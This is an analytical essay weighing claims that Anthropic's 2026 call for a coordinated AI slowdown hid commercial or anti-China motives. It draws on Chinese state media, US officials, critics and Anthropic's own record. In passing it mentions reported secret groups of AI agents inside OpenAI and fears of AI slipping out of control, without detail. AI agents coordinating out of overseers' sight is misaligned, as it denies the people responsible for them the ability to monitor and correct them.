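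Liu Dian of Fudan University explained how this could happen even if no rule mentions competitors. Safety tests, outside audits and compliance work cost money, which would slow challengers more than leaders. If they cost each developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), a company with tens of billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up might have to give up. The reporters connect this argument to Nobel laureate George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which describes how industries obtain regulation that serves their own interests.

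Liu Dian's argument is plausible, but Amodei's proposals concern frontier companies and models, so most small developers would face no new costs. A company would start to face them just as it caught up with the leaders, however, and that is the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

### Companies that keep expanding

The investigation's main evidence for the strong claim is Anthropic's behaviour. If a company truly believed that the frontier should slow down, the reporters argue, it would act accordingly. They list what Anthropic had recently agreed to spend on computing power:

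- $35 billion with Lambda, a company backed by the chipmaker Nvidia
- $45 billion with Nscale
- about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, or $15 billion a year
- more than $100 billion to Amazon Web Services over ten years

The Global Times adds that the Wall Street Journal had also noticed the tension between Anthropic's call to slow AI and its own work, which it had not paused or slowed. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, shortly before Altman endorsed the slowdown.

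A company's spending is usually better evidence of its plans than its publications, so Anthropic's computing contracts deserve some weight. But Amodei called for all the leading companies to slow down together, and he did not promise that Anthropic would go first. A company can want a joint slowdown and still keep pace with its competitors until one begins. Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its existing customers, and the contract totals do not separate that use from training new models. However, a company that owes such sums needs its revenue to keep growing, which will make a real slowdown painful to accept.

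The Global Times also finds the timing suspicious. The day before the essay appeared, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang suggested that a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". That is possible, but the essay also followed Coxon's resignation and the report on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, so the timing does not favour any one of these explanations. Altman backed the slowdown while ruling out a listing for OpenAI in 2026, so a desire to impress investors before a listing does not explain his support well.

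Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Anthropic later offered to delay one training run by six weeks, so he was not entirely right, but such a short delay is only weak evidence against him.

Qi's article applies the charge to the whole American debate. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei wanted a slowdown and new laws, but the experts in the article attributed both positions to a wish to contain China and preserve American dominance. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

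The experts are right that Amodei and Johnson share the premise that the United States must stay ahead. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one are both evidence of a plan to contain China, it is hard to think of an American position that would not be. The article also weakens the commercial explanation. Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent want to stay ahead of China too, and neither runs an AI company, so Amodei could have reached the same view without thinking about Anthropic's sales.

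### How the paper used its witnesses

At least ten Chinese experts criticise the slowdown, or the American thinking behind it, in the three English pieces, but they may not all be independent of the paper. In the investigation, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences says that China, as the largest and most open supplier in global AI, "has long ceased to be a variable that can be 'excluded'". The unsigned Chinese commentary had contained almost the same sentence five days earlier. Wang may have written the commentary or borrowed from it, or the paper may have given him its own words. In any of these cases, the sentence should not count as a second opinion.

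The Western critics are independent of Beijing, which makes them more useful to the paper. The news report quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, through the BBC, as saying that Amodei wants to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The quotation is about Anthropic's power over everyone else and does not mention China. The report also says that The Atlantic "raised similar questions". However, in the passages it quotes, The Atlantic is describing what sceptics think, including its prediction that "some people" would dismiss the essay as posturing, and these passages do not show that the magazine agrees.

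In their investigation, the reporters present David Sacks, a former White House AI official, as an American who "saw through" the slowdown. They quote him as writing, "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic". A motive that is not purely altruistic may still be partly altruistic, so the investigation's conclusion that the executives want market dominance "rather than altruistic concerns about safety" does not follow from what Sacks wrote. The reporters also do not mention his views on China, though he shares the ambition that the Global Times condemns. According to Hu's post of 13 September, Sacks had recently warned that the United States had only three to six months before it lost its advantage, and had to act at once.

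Other Western critics thought that a slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026) made that complaint in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd two days before the investigation came out. Qi reports a similar worry from Johnson but presents it as further proof of containment. Global Times readers therefore had little chance to consider that the plan might reduce the United States' lead, which fits poorly with the claim that it was meant to preserve that lead.

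### What the two ministries said

Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, commented twice, and neither reply contains the Global Times accusation. The Chinese wording of his first reply, on 14 September, given in Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" than to "fear-mongering", which is easy to misread as a dismissal of warnings about AI. The reporter had asked about an American claim that China's AI was a threat. Sputnik's *中國外交部：散播各種威脅敘事只會干擾人工智能全球治理進程* (2026) gives a fuller version of the question, in which the reporter mentions both the weekend's calls to slow down, by Elon Musk and others, and the idea that a Chinese advantage could endanger American security.

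Guo was therefore probably objecting to the description of China as a threat, not to the idea of slowing down. The Global Times published both interpretations. Qi wrote that Guo was responding to the "slow down" narrative, while the investigation two days later said the question concerned Amodei's argument about a Chinese advantage. The Associated Press said only that the question was about the essay.

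The next day, a reporter asked Guo to elaborate and to say how China assessed dangers such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (Shao and Wu, 2026) gives the exchange in Chinese. Guo replied that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against loss of control. He said China took the risks seriously, and noted that Chinese authorities had published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework the day before. He did not discuss biological weapons. Xinhua's English account, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), mentions only the risks of AI in general in that part of the question.

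Guo mainly objected that no country or company could find an effective solution alone, and he wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. This left more room for negotiation than the commentary did, because a government that officially worries about losing control of AI could still discuss the pace of AI development in a forum it accepts.

The commerce ministry's statement, which some Western readers took for a reply to the essay, called the American agencies' advisory on distillation "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan wrote that the ministry had said this about the essay, and her article's subheading mocked Beijing for treating a blog post like White House policy. The statement could not have been about the essay, because Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*,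 reported it in the Global Times late on 9 September, three days before Amodei published.

The mistake probably came from the 14 September news report that Stan cites. Towards the end, it mentions the ministry's statement and notes that Amodei had also called for a crackdown on distillation. But the reporters wrote that the ministry had spoken "just days before" the essay. Without the misdated remark, the paper's coverage contains no commerce ministry comment on Amodei's plan.

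The statement does show that officials had already connected American security policy with private profit. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of tying the interests of individual companies and investors to national security. It also says that some American AI companies abuse their market position by putting broad geographical restrictions in their user agreements, and that the distillation charges seem designed to justify those terms. The shorter English version, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), omits these passages but keeps the general charges of monopoly and double standards. The ministry named no company, but its complaint resembled the one the Global Times made against Anthropic five days later.

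## Other readings in the United States and China

Several American critics also accused Amodei of self-interest, but they thought he was targeting open-source developers or trying to control the rules. Others accused him of helping China. Engineers and scholars in China distrusted Anthropic for reasons that had little to do with the Global Times.

### Critics of Anthropic's power

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Anthropic of a commercial motive about a day before the Global Times did. He posted the accusation at 10.27 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). On 30 August, responding to an article by Dwarkesh Patel about secret groups of AI agents inside OpenAI, he had predicted that the story would start "Phase2 of 'shut down open source'", in which companies would argue that if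 they could not control their own closed models, freely available ones would be worse. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used* (2026) reproduces that post. He had his explanation before Anthropic's essay appeared, as the Global Times did in July.

Whether the plan would stop open source depends on its details. Leavy reads it as requiring an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so such a rule would end open releases of frontier models. Requiring outside evaluators and tests before release would not, because an open-weight developer can comply with both and still publish its model.

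A rule against open models would heavily affect Chinese companies, whichever developers Amodei had in mind. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models and notes that users downloaded one of them, Qwen, three billion times in six months. But the rule would also hurt American open-weight developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress on 15 September that developing open-source AI in America was key to pushing back against China, as Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. If Palihapitiya was right about Amodei's aim, Amodei was working against part of the administration's strategy for competing with China.

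David Sacks, who advises the president on science and technology, suggested a different commercial motive. The Global Times quoted his line about altruism, and a longer extract in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) gives his reasons. He argued that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face huge liability claims, and that customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. After the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, he wrote, it was "simply good business" to trade some raw power for reliability. On this account, Anthropic could be both self-interested and careful without being motivated by Chinese competition. Sacks also accused the companies of wanting a "cartel" and a regulatory approval process that would override product liability. The liability charge fits Amodei poorly, since he opposed weakening companies' liability in November.

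Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, concedes more to Amodei than Sacks or Palihapitiya does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them as soon as they got in its way.

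Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside banks, but banks have supervisors because the government requires them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply to work at Anthropic, while evaluators paid the same amount would owe their salaries to the same people who fund the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

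This is a good reason to make evaluators compulsory and to pay them from an independent source. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's position, because he asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself therefore goes too far, and Karpf acknowledges that Amodei wants government mandates. His narrower complaint is that these mandates would copy what Anthropic already does, so its competitors would be the ones that had to adjust. Those competitors would be mostly American, since a US mandate would bind American companies first. Karpf also includes coordination with China among the proposals he calls "potentially good ideas".

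Of these critics, Shultz sounds most like the Global Times. His article's subtitle accuses Amodei of "agitating for an AI Cold War". He argues that a company founder should not make diplomatic recommendations for the United States, especially ones that inflame tensions with the country it most needs to work with on AI safety. He adds that only one country currently relies on AI for military dominance, and that it is not China. But he welcomes the evaluators described in Amodei's essay and is glad that the heads of rival companies are talking to one another. Unlike the Chinese commentary, which treated the call for a slowdown as a disguise, Shultz takes it seriously, though he wishes Amodei had left China policy to diplomats.

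Some of the better evidence that the fear is sincere comes from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity this decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the posts. Coxon had little reason to flatter a company he accused of gambling with people's lives. But he was describing the industry in general and did not vouch for Amodei's reasons for wanting export controls.

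### The complaint that slowing down helps China

President Trump shared the Global Times's doubts about Amodei's sincerity but took the opposite view of whom a slowdown would help. On 14 September he wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it. The day before, he had blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Beijing, however, responded publicly on 14 September by complaining about fear-mongering.

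Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. These objections differ because a slowdown would be a waste of time if the concerns are overblown, whatever Amodei's motives, while concerns that are merely self-serving could still be about a real danger.

The most quoted version of the complaint came from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who told CNN on 13 September that "China will overlap us". Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, presented this as a warning against regulation. The fuller quotation in ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) shows that Johnson was rejecting a moratorium, which Amodei had not asked for.

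Johnson was also less hostile to safety rules than the phrase suggests. He told NBC the same day that AI needed "some guardrails", as long as the United States kept its edge over China (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He wanted the companies to take the lead, and proposed a meeting between their leaders, members of Congress and Trump. Companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House gathering on 29 September, which Johnson afterwards called one of the "most historic" ever held (Johnson, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*).

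Other politicians were more willing to act. Phifer quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who wanted "decisive action" to slow development and cited the chief executives in support. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, asked for guardrails to protect Americans while "making sure China doesn't win the AI race". Like Amodei, she combines safety with a wish to stay ahead of China, which suggests that a person can want both without having a company to protect.

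The Free Beacon, a conservative news site, objected to the last part of Amodei's plan, saying that cooperating with China on "global pacing" would mean "ceding the American edge". It endorsed a comparison of Amodei to Robert Oppenheimer, who told President Truman in 1945 that he had blood on his hands and wanted atomic energy under international control. The comparison is unfair to Amodei in one respect, because he proposed to limit the American slowdown to the size of America's lead and to deny China advanced chips in the meantime. The Free Beacon mentions neither condition.

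In Leavy's more detailed version, a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by being the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks the plan threatens both routes because it would discourage American open-weight models and slow the companies closest to superintelligence.

Bessent fits less neatly among these critics. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, but he said this before the essay was written, and Amodei cited him as an ally on that point. In early October Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that "safe" development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026),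 which is close to what Amodei wanted to attempt last.

The Global Times and these American critics cannot both be right about the plan's overall effect on the American lead over the same period. The Free Beacon's editors considered only the slowdown of American companies, which would shorten the lead. The Chinese commentary focused on the restrictions on China's chips and its access to American models, which would lengthen it. But both sides could be right about different kinds of lead, for example if the plan kept American companies further ahead at the frontier while Chinese companies took over the market for open-weight models.

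Their suspicions about motive are compatible. Amodei might want to hold China back but help it catch up by mistake. Anthropic might also gain customers from a plan that reduced the United States' lead, since a company's interests are not the same as its country's.

The hostile reception in Washington weakens the idea that safety was only a cover for containing China. Anthropic had asked for tighter controls in May without attaching a slowdown, and the administration was already accusing Chinese companies of distillation. A company that wanted only those measures would have done better to ask for them alone, since adding a slowdown annoyed the president, whose support Amodei needed. This doesn't rule out a commercial motive for the slowdown.

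### A DeepSeek engineer's post

On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a post on his personal WeChat blog. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translated parts of it for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. He expects AI to write them as well as he can within six months to a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies' models would improve and end his career even if he stopped.

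Liu sees two possible futures: communism, in which AI greatly raises everyone's standard of living, and the world of the dystopian video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He invited readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. Admitting that he was being dramatic, he wrote that such control would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because it makes powerful AI and gives it away. Zhang calls the Hitler comparison abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

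Liu's objection is closer to Palihapitiya's than to the Global Times's. He fears that one company will control a closed technology, and he would criticize an American company much less if it gave away its best models. He also distrusts OpenAI, though less. Like Amodei, he thinks it is pointless to stop alone while others carry on. Amodei concludes that the companies should slow down together, whereas Liu concludes that he has to join the race and should make the results free.

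He has his own interest in the dispute. DeepSeek competes with Anthropic, would suffer from tighter chip controls, and was one of the six companies that American agencies had accused of distillation five days earlier. That doesn't make his fear of concentrated power less sincere, but readers should allow for it as they do for Anthropic's commercial interests.

The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, mainly because of the passage about Anthropic, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). On 15 September, after the post had spread well beyond his usual readers, Liu wrote that he had not set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was and that the views were his own. Zhang found sympathetic coverage in the Chinese technology outlets Huxiu and 36Kr and in the state-owned Yicai. DeepSeek neither publicly supported Liu nor asked him to take the post down.

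Zhang describes the reaction on Chinese technologists' forums as overwhelmingly supportive. Commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human", and dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. She concludes that the Chinese who know the American AI community best are starting to think it is "motivated by nothing more than anti-Chinese ideology". Comments on a viral post are a poor sample of Chinese engineers, so opinion may have changed less than it appears. The charge of anti-Chinese ideology also differs from the one about profits, because someone hostile to China on principle would want chip controls even if they cost his company money.

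### Why Chinese analysts look for the money

Zhang recalls explaining Amodei's worldview to a Chinese attendee at an AI conference in Seoul that summer. The man reads machine learning papers and works closely with researchers. Amodei prefers liberal democracy to authoritarianism, she said, and thinks AI may greatly increase national power, so he wants democracies to dominate it and supports export controls on China. The man was baffled. "It's this straightforward?" he asked, and wanted to know if there was anything else.

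Zhang thinks many Chinese interpreters make the same mistake. Political analysts in Beijing read the same papers and social media as Americans, but look to company balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American leaders do. She attributes this to a habit of conspiratorial thinking that dates from the Maoist decades and leads them to look for a coordinated plot against China. In her view, they miss how strongly some Americans believe what they say and how much those Americans fight among themselves. She doesn't think the analysts' methods are wrong, and she grants that no trillion-dollar company runs on ideology alone.

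She argues that engineers are angry for a different reason. They worked in an international profession and assumed that their American counterparts shared their technical hopes and business sense. They are now discovering that some of those Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War.

If Zhang is right about Amodei, then the Global Times is right that one of his aims is to hold China back, as he openly says. But he would hold that aim on principle, so there would be no need to suppose, as the newspaper does, that he was protecting Anthropic's sales or using safety as a pretext.

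Scholars at Fudan University had already taken the approach she describes. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. It called for the leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published on 17 June, points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the call and had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

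The Fudan analysts also argue that a safety warning based on figures about what a company's AI can do doubles as advertising, whether or not the company intends it to. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code recently added to its internal software. It offered this as a sign that AI was beginning to speed up its own development, but an investor could read the same figure as proof that the product works.

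Their method works less well for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They treat the company's refusal to allow certain military uses as part of building a responsible brand, though they report that Anthropic expected the resulting ban to cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A good reputation can be worth losing money for, but an analyst who counts both profitable and costly decisions as marketing has no way to tell when a company is acting from conviction.

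Zhang's historical explanation can account for only part of this suspicion, because the Fudan analysts draw much of their case from Americans. They quote Sam Altman, who had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" some months before he endorsed Amodei's call. Holger Mueller, an analyst at the American firm Constellation Research, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or to slow its competitors and gain room for its own work. Sacks said Anthropic wanted to suppress cheaper open-source models.

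### Chinese views on losing control of AI

Some who distrusted Anthropic still paid attention to the danger it described. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, the Global Times told Chinese readers that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates the report, which relays the warning from Axios. The newspaper was willing to publish the fear before Amodei tied it to restrictions on China.

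The Global Times interviews with specialists are weak evidence of how Chinese scientists who study loss of control received the September essay, because the newspaper was hostile to the essay and chose and edited the specialists' remarks. The Fudan analysis is independent of that coverage, but it is about the June proposal.

Its objections to a pause are practical, and most of them apply equally to the September plan. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders have little chance of detecting a better algorithm. No independent body has agreed standards yet for checking that a laboratory has stopped. Several generations of models could appear before anyone signed an agreement. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source projects would remain outside any agreement among the largest companies.

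The Fudan analysts see a verification problem on the American side too. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified military networks. The analysts argue that leading AI research is moving into places that outsiders cannot inspect. Amodei worries about whether China would keep a promise to slow down, and Beijing would have the same difficulty checking American laboratories that work with the military.

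They also noticed that Anthropic's June proposal called for well-resourced laboratories in different countries to act under the same conditions, which implied that both the United States and China would have to take part. In September, Amodei proposed that democracies begin without China and slow down by no more than their lead. Chinese readers who had followed both proposals could reasonably conclude that Anthropic now expected less from cooperation with China, or wanted it less.

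Western observers disagree about how far Chinese and American ideas of AI safety overlap. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, once wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, quotes this sentence in order to question it. Clark's view is also in tension with Amodei's claim that Chinese developers would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing.

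The China Media Project warns against reading too much into a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed. The pledge is hard to interpret partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A promise of AI *anquan* could refer to preventing runaway models or to protecting data and political stability. Guo Jiakun's comments in September were less ambiguous because he specifically mentioned loss of control.

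In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a cycle since 2017 in which the Chinese government has shifted its emphasis between controlling AI and using it for growth. The shifts follow the government's view of China's economy and of how Chinese technology compares with that of other countries. If believing that China is behind pushes Beijing towards growth, the chip controls that Amodei wants could make it less willing to slow down, even if Chinese scientists share his fears.

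## Did Anthropic's China policy come before the competition?

Anthropic's policy on China came before serious Chinese competition. In July 2023, Amodei asked the US Senate to protect the American lead in chips, about eighteen months before a Chinese model first alarmed American AI companies. His call for a general slowdown came much later, when Chinese models were already close behind.

The commercial explanation in the Global Times depends on competition. Xiao Qian told the newspaper that fast-improving Chinese open-weight models were challenging Anthropic. Those models cannot have caused a policy that predates them, though they may explain why Anthropic later pressed it harder and added to it.

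Competition from China arrived in two steps. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and NBC DFW reported that the company's app topped Apple's App Store and shook American markets. Soon afterwards, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States and one in China were making near-frontier models. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to rattle Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

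| Date | Anthropic or Amodei on China | Anthropic or Amodei on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Secure chips, chipmaking equipment and trained models | Safety tests may cause a "substantial slowdown" |
| September 2023 | Nothing new | Anthropic will pause if its safety measures fall behind |
| October 2024 | Democracies should block adversaries' access to chips | Democracies should scale up quickly |
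| January 2025, after R1 | Chip controls matter more than before | Nothing new |
| September 2025 | Anthropic stops serving majority-Chinese-owned companies | Nothing new |
| January 2026 | Blocking chips may be the most important single step | A substantial slowdown is "untenable", a slight one possible |
| February 2026 | Three Chinese companies have distilled Claude | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
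| May 2026 | The US should lead by 12 to 24 months and win world markets | Nothing new |
| June 2026 | Democracies should share chips and deny them to adversaries | The world should have the option of a verified joint pause |
| July 2026, after Kimi K3 | No ban on open-weight models, but tighter chip and distillation rules | Governments should help develop tools for pacing |

### Before DeepSeek

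Amodei's *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee three recommendations, the first of which was to secure the AI supply chain so that the United States could keep its lead and keep the technology away from "bad actors". The supply chain he described included chipmaking equipment, training chips, and trained models, which thieves could copy. He did not name China, but he warned that if America gave up AI, it would hand the technology's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". The United States had already restricted chip sales to China in 2022, so he was supporting an existing policy.

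He also recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests during development and before release. He said strict standards might slow AI development substantially because AI was so hard to control, and that the slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped companies would instead race to meet the standards.

Amodei then argued that protecting the supply chain would give America "breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. This is also the central argument of the September 2026 essay. When he made it, Anthropic had just launched Claude 2 and its important competitors were American, so keeping chips from China would have won it few customers. He could still have had a commercial reason to recommend compulsory testing, which might have hurt smaller American companies, but that reason would have had nothing to do with China.

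In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a more ambitious plan, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, in part by "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips". It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. It would also isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain as everyone else.

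This is containment by most definitions, so the Global Times was right about Amodei's aim. It was wrong that he concealed it, because he had published it as a strategy for democracies to prevail almost two years before the newspaper made its claim. He later used the word himself, writing in January 2026 that a dominant democratic coalition could "contain" autocracies, and in June that it could "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

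The 2024 strategy is harder to reconcile with a safety motive. Amodei wanted the coalition to scale up quickly, and he described a military and political advantage without asking democracies to use it to slow down. He had linked holding China back with taking more care at home when he spoke to the Senate, but he did not make that link in the 2024 proposal.

### After DeepSeek

A few weeks before R1 came out, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, published an article calling for stronger chip controls. DeepSeek had already released an earlier model, V3, in late December, and Amodei later wrote that V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic had noticed it at the time. So only the statements from 2023 and 2024, and not this article, clearly came before the competition.

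At the end of January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might turn more of it to military use. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the relevant generation. Amodei thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

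He denied that export controls were "a way to duck the competition". He wrote that American companies would still need better models and that he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. But the same essay also promoted his product. He described DeepSeek's model as close to American ones that were 7 to 10 months older, and said that on coding and some other tasks "there's just no comparison" between it and Claude.

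Amodei did not say in that essay that an American lead would leave time for safety work, but he came closer in an interview that *ChinaTalk* published a week later, on 5 February (Schneider, 2025). Schneider asked how someone who had warned for years about racing could support export controls. Amodei replied that he was still worried about a race, and that if the two countries were level at every stage, almost nothing would stop either from pressing on. On this view, a clear lead makes restraint possible, at least for the country that has it.

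Amodei did campaign harder once China had a serious competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that he had called for technological sanctions on China "particularly after" DeepSeek's breakthrough. That timing fits a wish to protect sales, but someone worried about Chinese military power would also have become more worried when a Chinese company caught up.

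### Chinese customers

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China when R1 appeared, but Chinese companies could still reach Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route on 4 September 2025 by barring any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other unsupported countries. Anthropic's reason was that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

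Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first American AI company to limit sales in this way, and that an executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later spoke of "several hundred million dollars". Both figures come from Anthropic. The company could afford the loss, as RTÉ put its valuation at $183 billion that month, but it gave up customers whom its American competitors were free to serve.

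The ban is ambiguous evidence of sacrifice, because Anthropic was turning away customers but also denying competitors a useful tool. The Decoder reported that one of Anthropic's stated concerns was that Chinese companies could use Claude to speed up their own AI development, including by distillation. The businesses likely to be affected included ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which all develop AI models. However, Anthropic did not limit the ban to companies that build AI, as it could have done if it cared only about competitors.

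Amodei presented the ban as proof that Anthropic was consistent. In Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025), he says that Anthropic was asking chipmakers to do what it had already done, and was not trying to manipulate the chip market. Anthropic does have an interest in that market. It needs huge numbers of chips, which might be easier to buy if Chinese companies could not buy them. But Anthropic did not need to give up its own customers to seek cheaper chips.

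The lost revenue also became politically useful to Anthropic. The company cited it in a statement that defended its record on American AI leadership and answered claims that its models were politically biased. Amodei cited it again in February 2026, during the dispute with the Pentagon, as NDTV reported. That doesn't show that Anthropic imposed the ban to win favour in Washington. If it did, the ban didn't stop the government from ordering its agencies to stop using Claude the same month.

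### Hacking and copied models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations worldwide, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attribution to the Chinese state was Anthropic's own. The company detected the campaign in mid-September, after it had announced the customer ban, so the hacking cannot explain the ban. But the campaign gave Anthropic a concrete example of the danger it had been describing.

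In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. All three were among the companies American agencies named in September, but the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's figures.

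Anthropic's opposition to distillation is the part of its China policy that best fits the commercial explanation. Amodei did not include distillation among the dangers he described to the Senate in 2023, and in January 2025 he expressly took no position on reports that DeepSeek had done it. By 2026 he wanted the government to stop it. The demand therefore came after the competition, and meeting it would protect something Anthropic sells. But the delay has an innocent explanation, since nobody had much reason to worry about Chinese distillation until Chinese companies could make good use of it.

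The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds it odd that an industry sued for training on allegedly pirated books would complain about distillation. The comparison is embarrassing for AI companies, but it has little bearing on whether distillation helps China catch up.

### From chips to world markets

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, contains his fullest account of why he fears China. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies come second on his list, and AI companies fourth. He says he has no animus toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. He also says refusing to sell chips and chipmaking tools to China is perhaps the most important action available. Earlier that month, at the World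 Economic Forum in Davos, he compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Harvey (2026), in *Anthropic CEO*.

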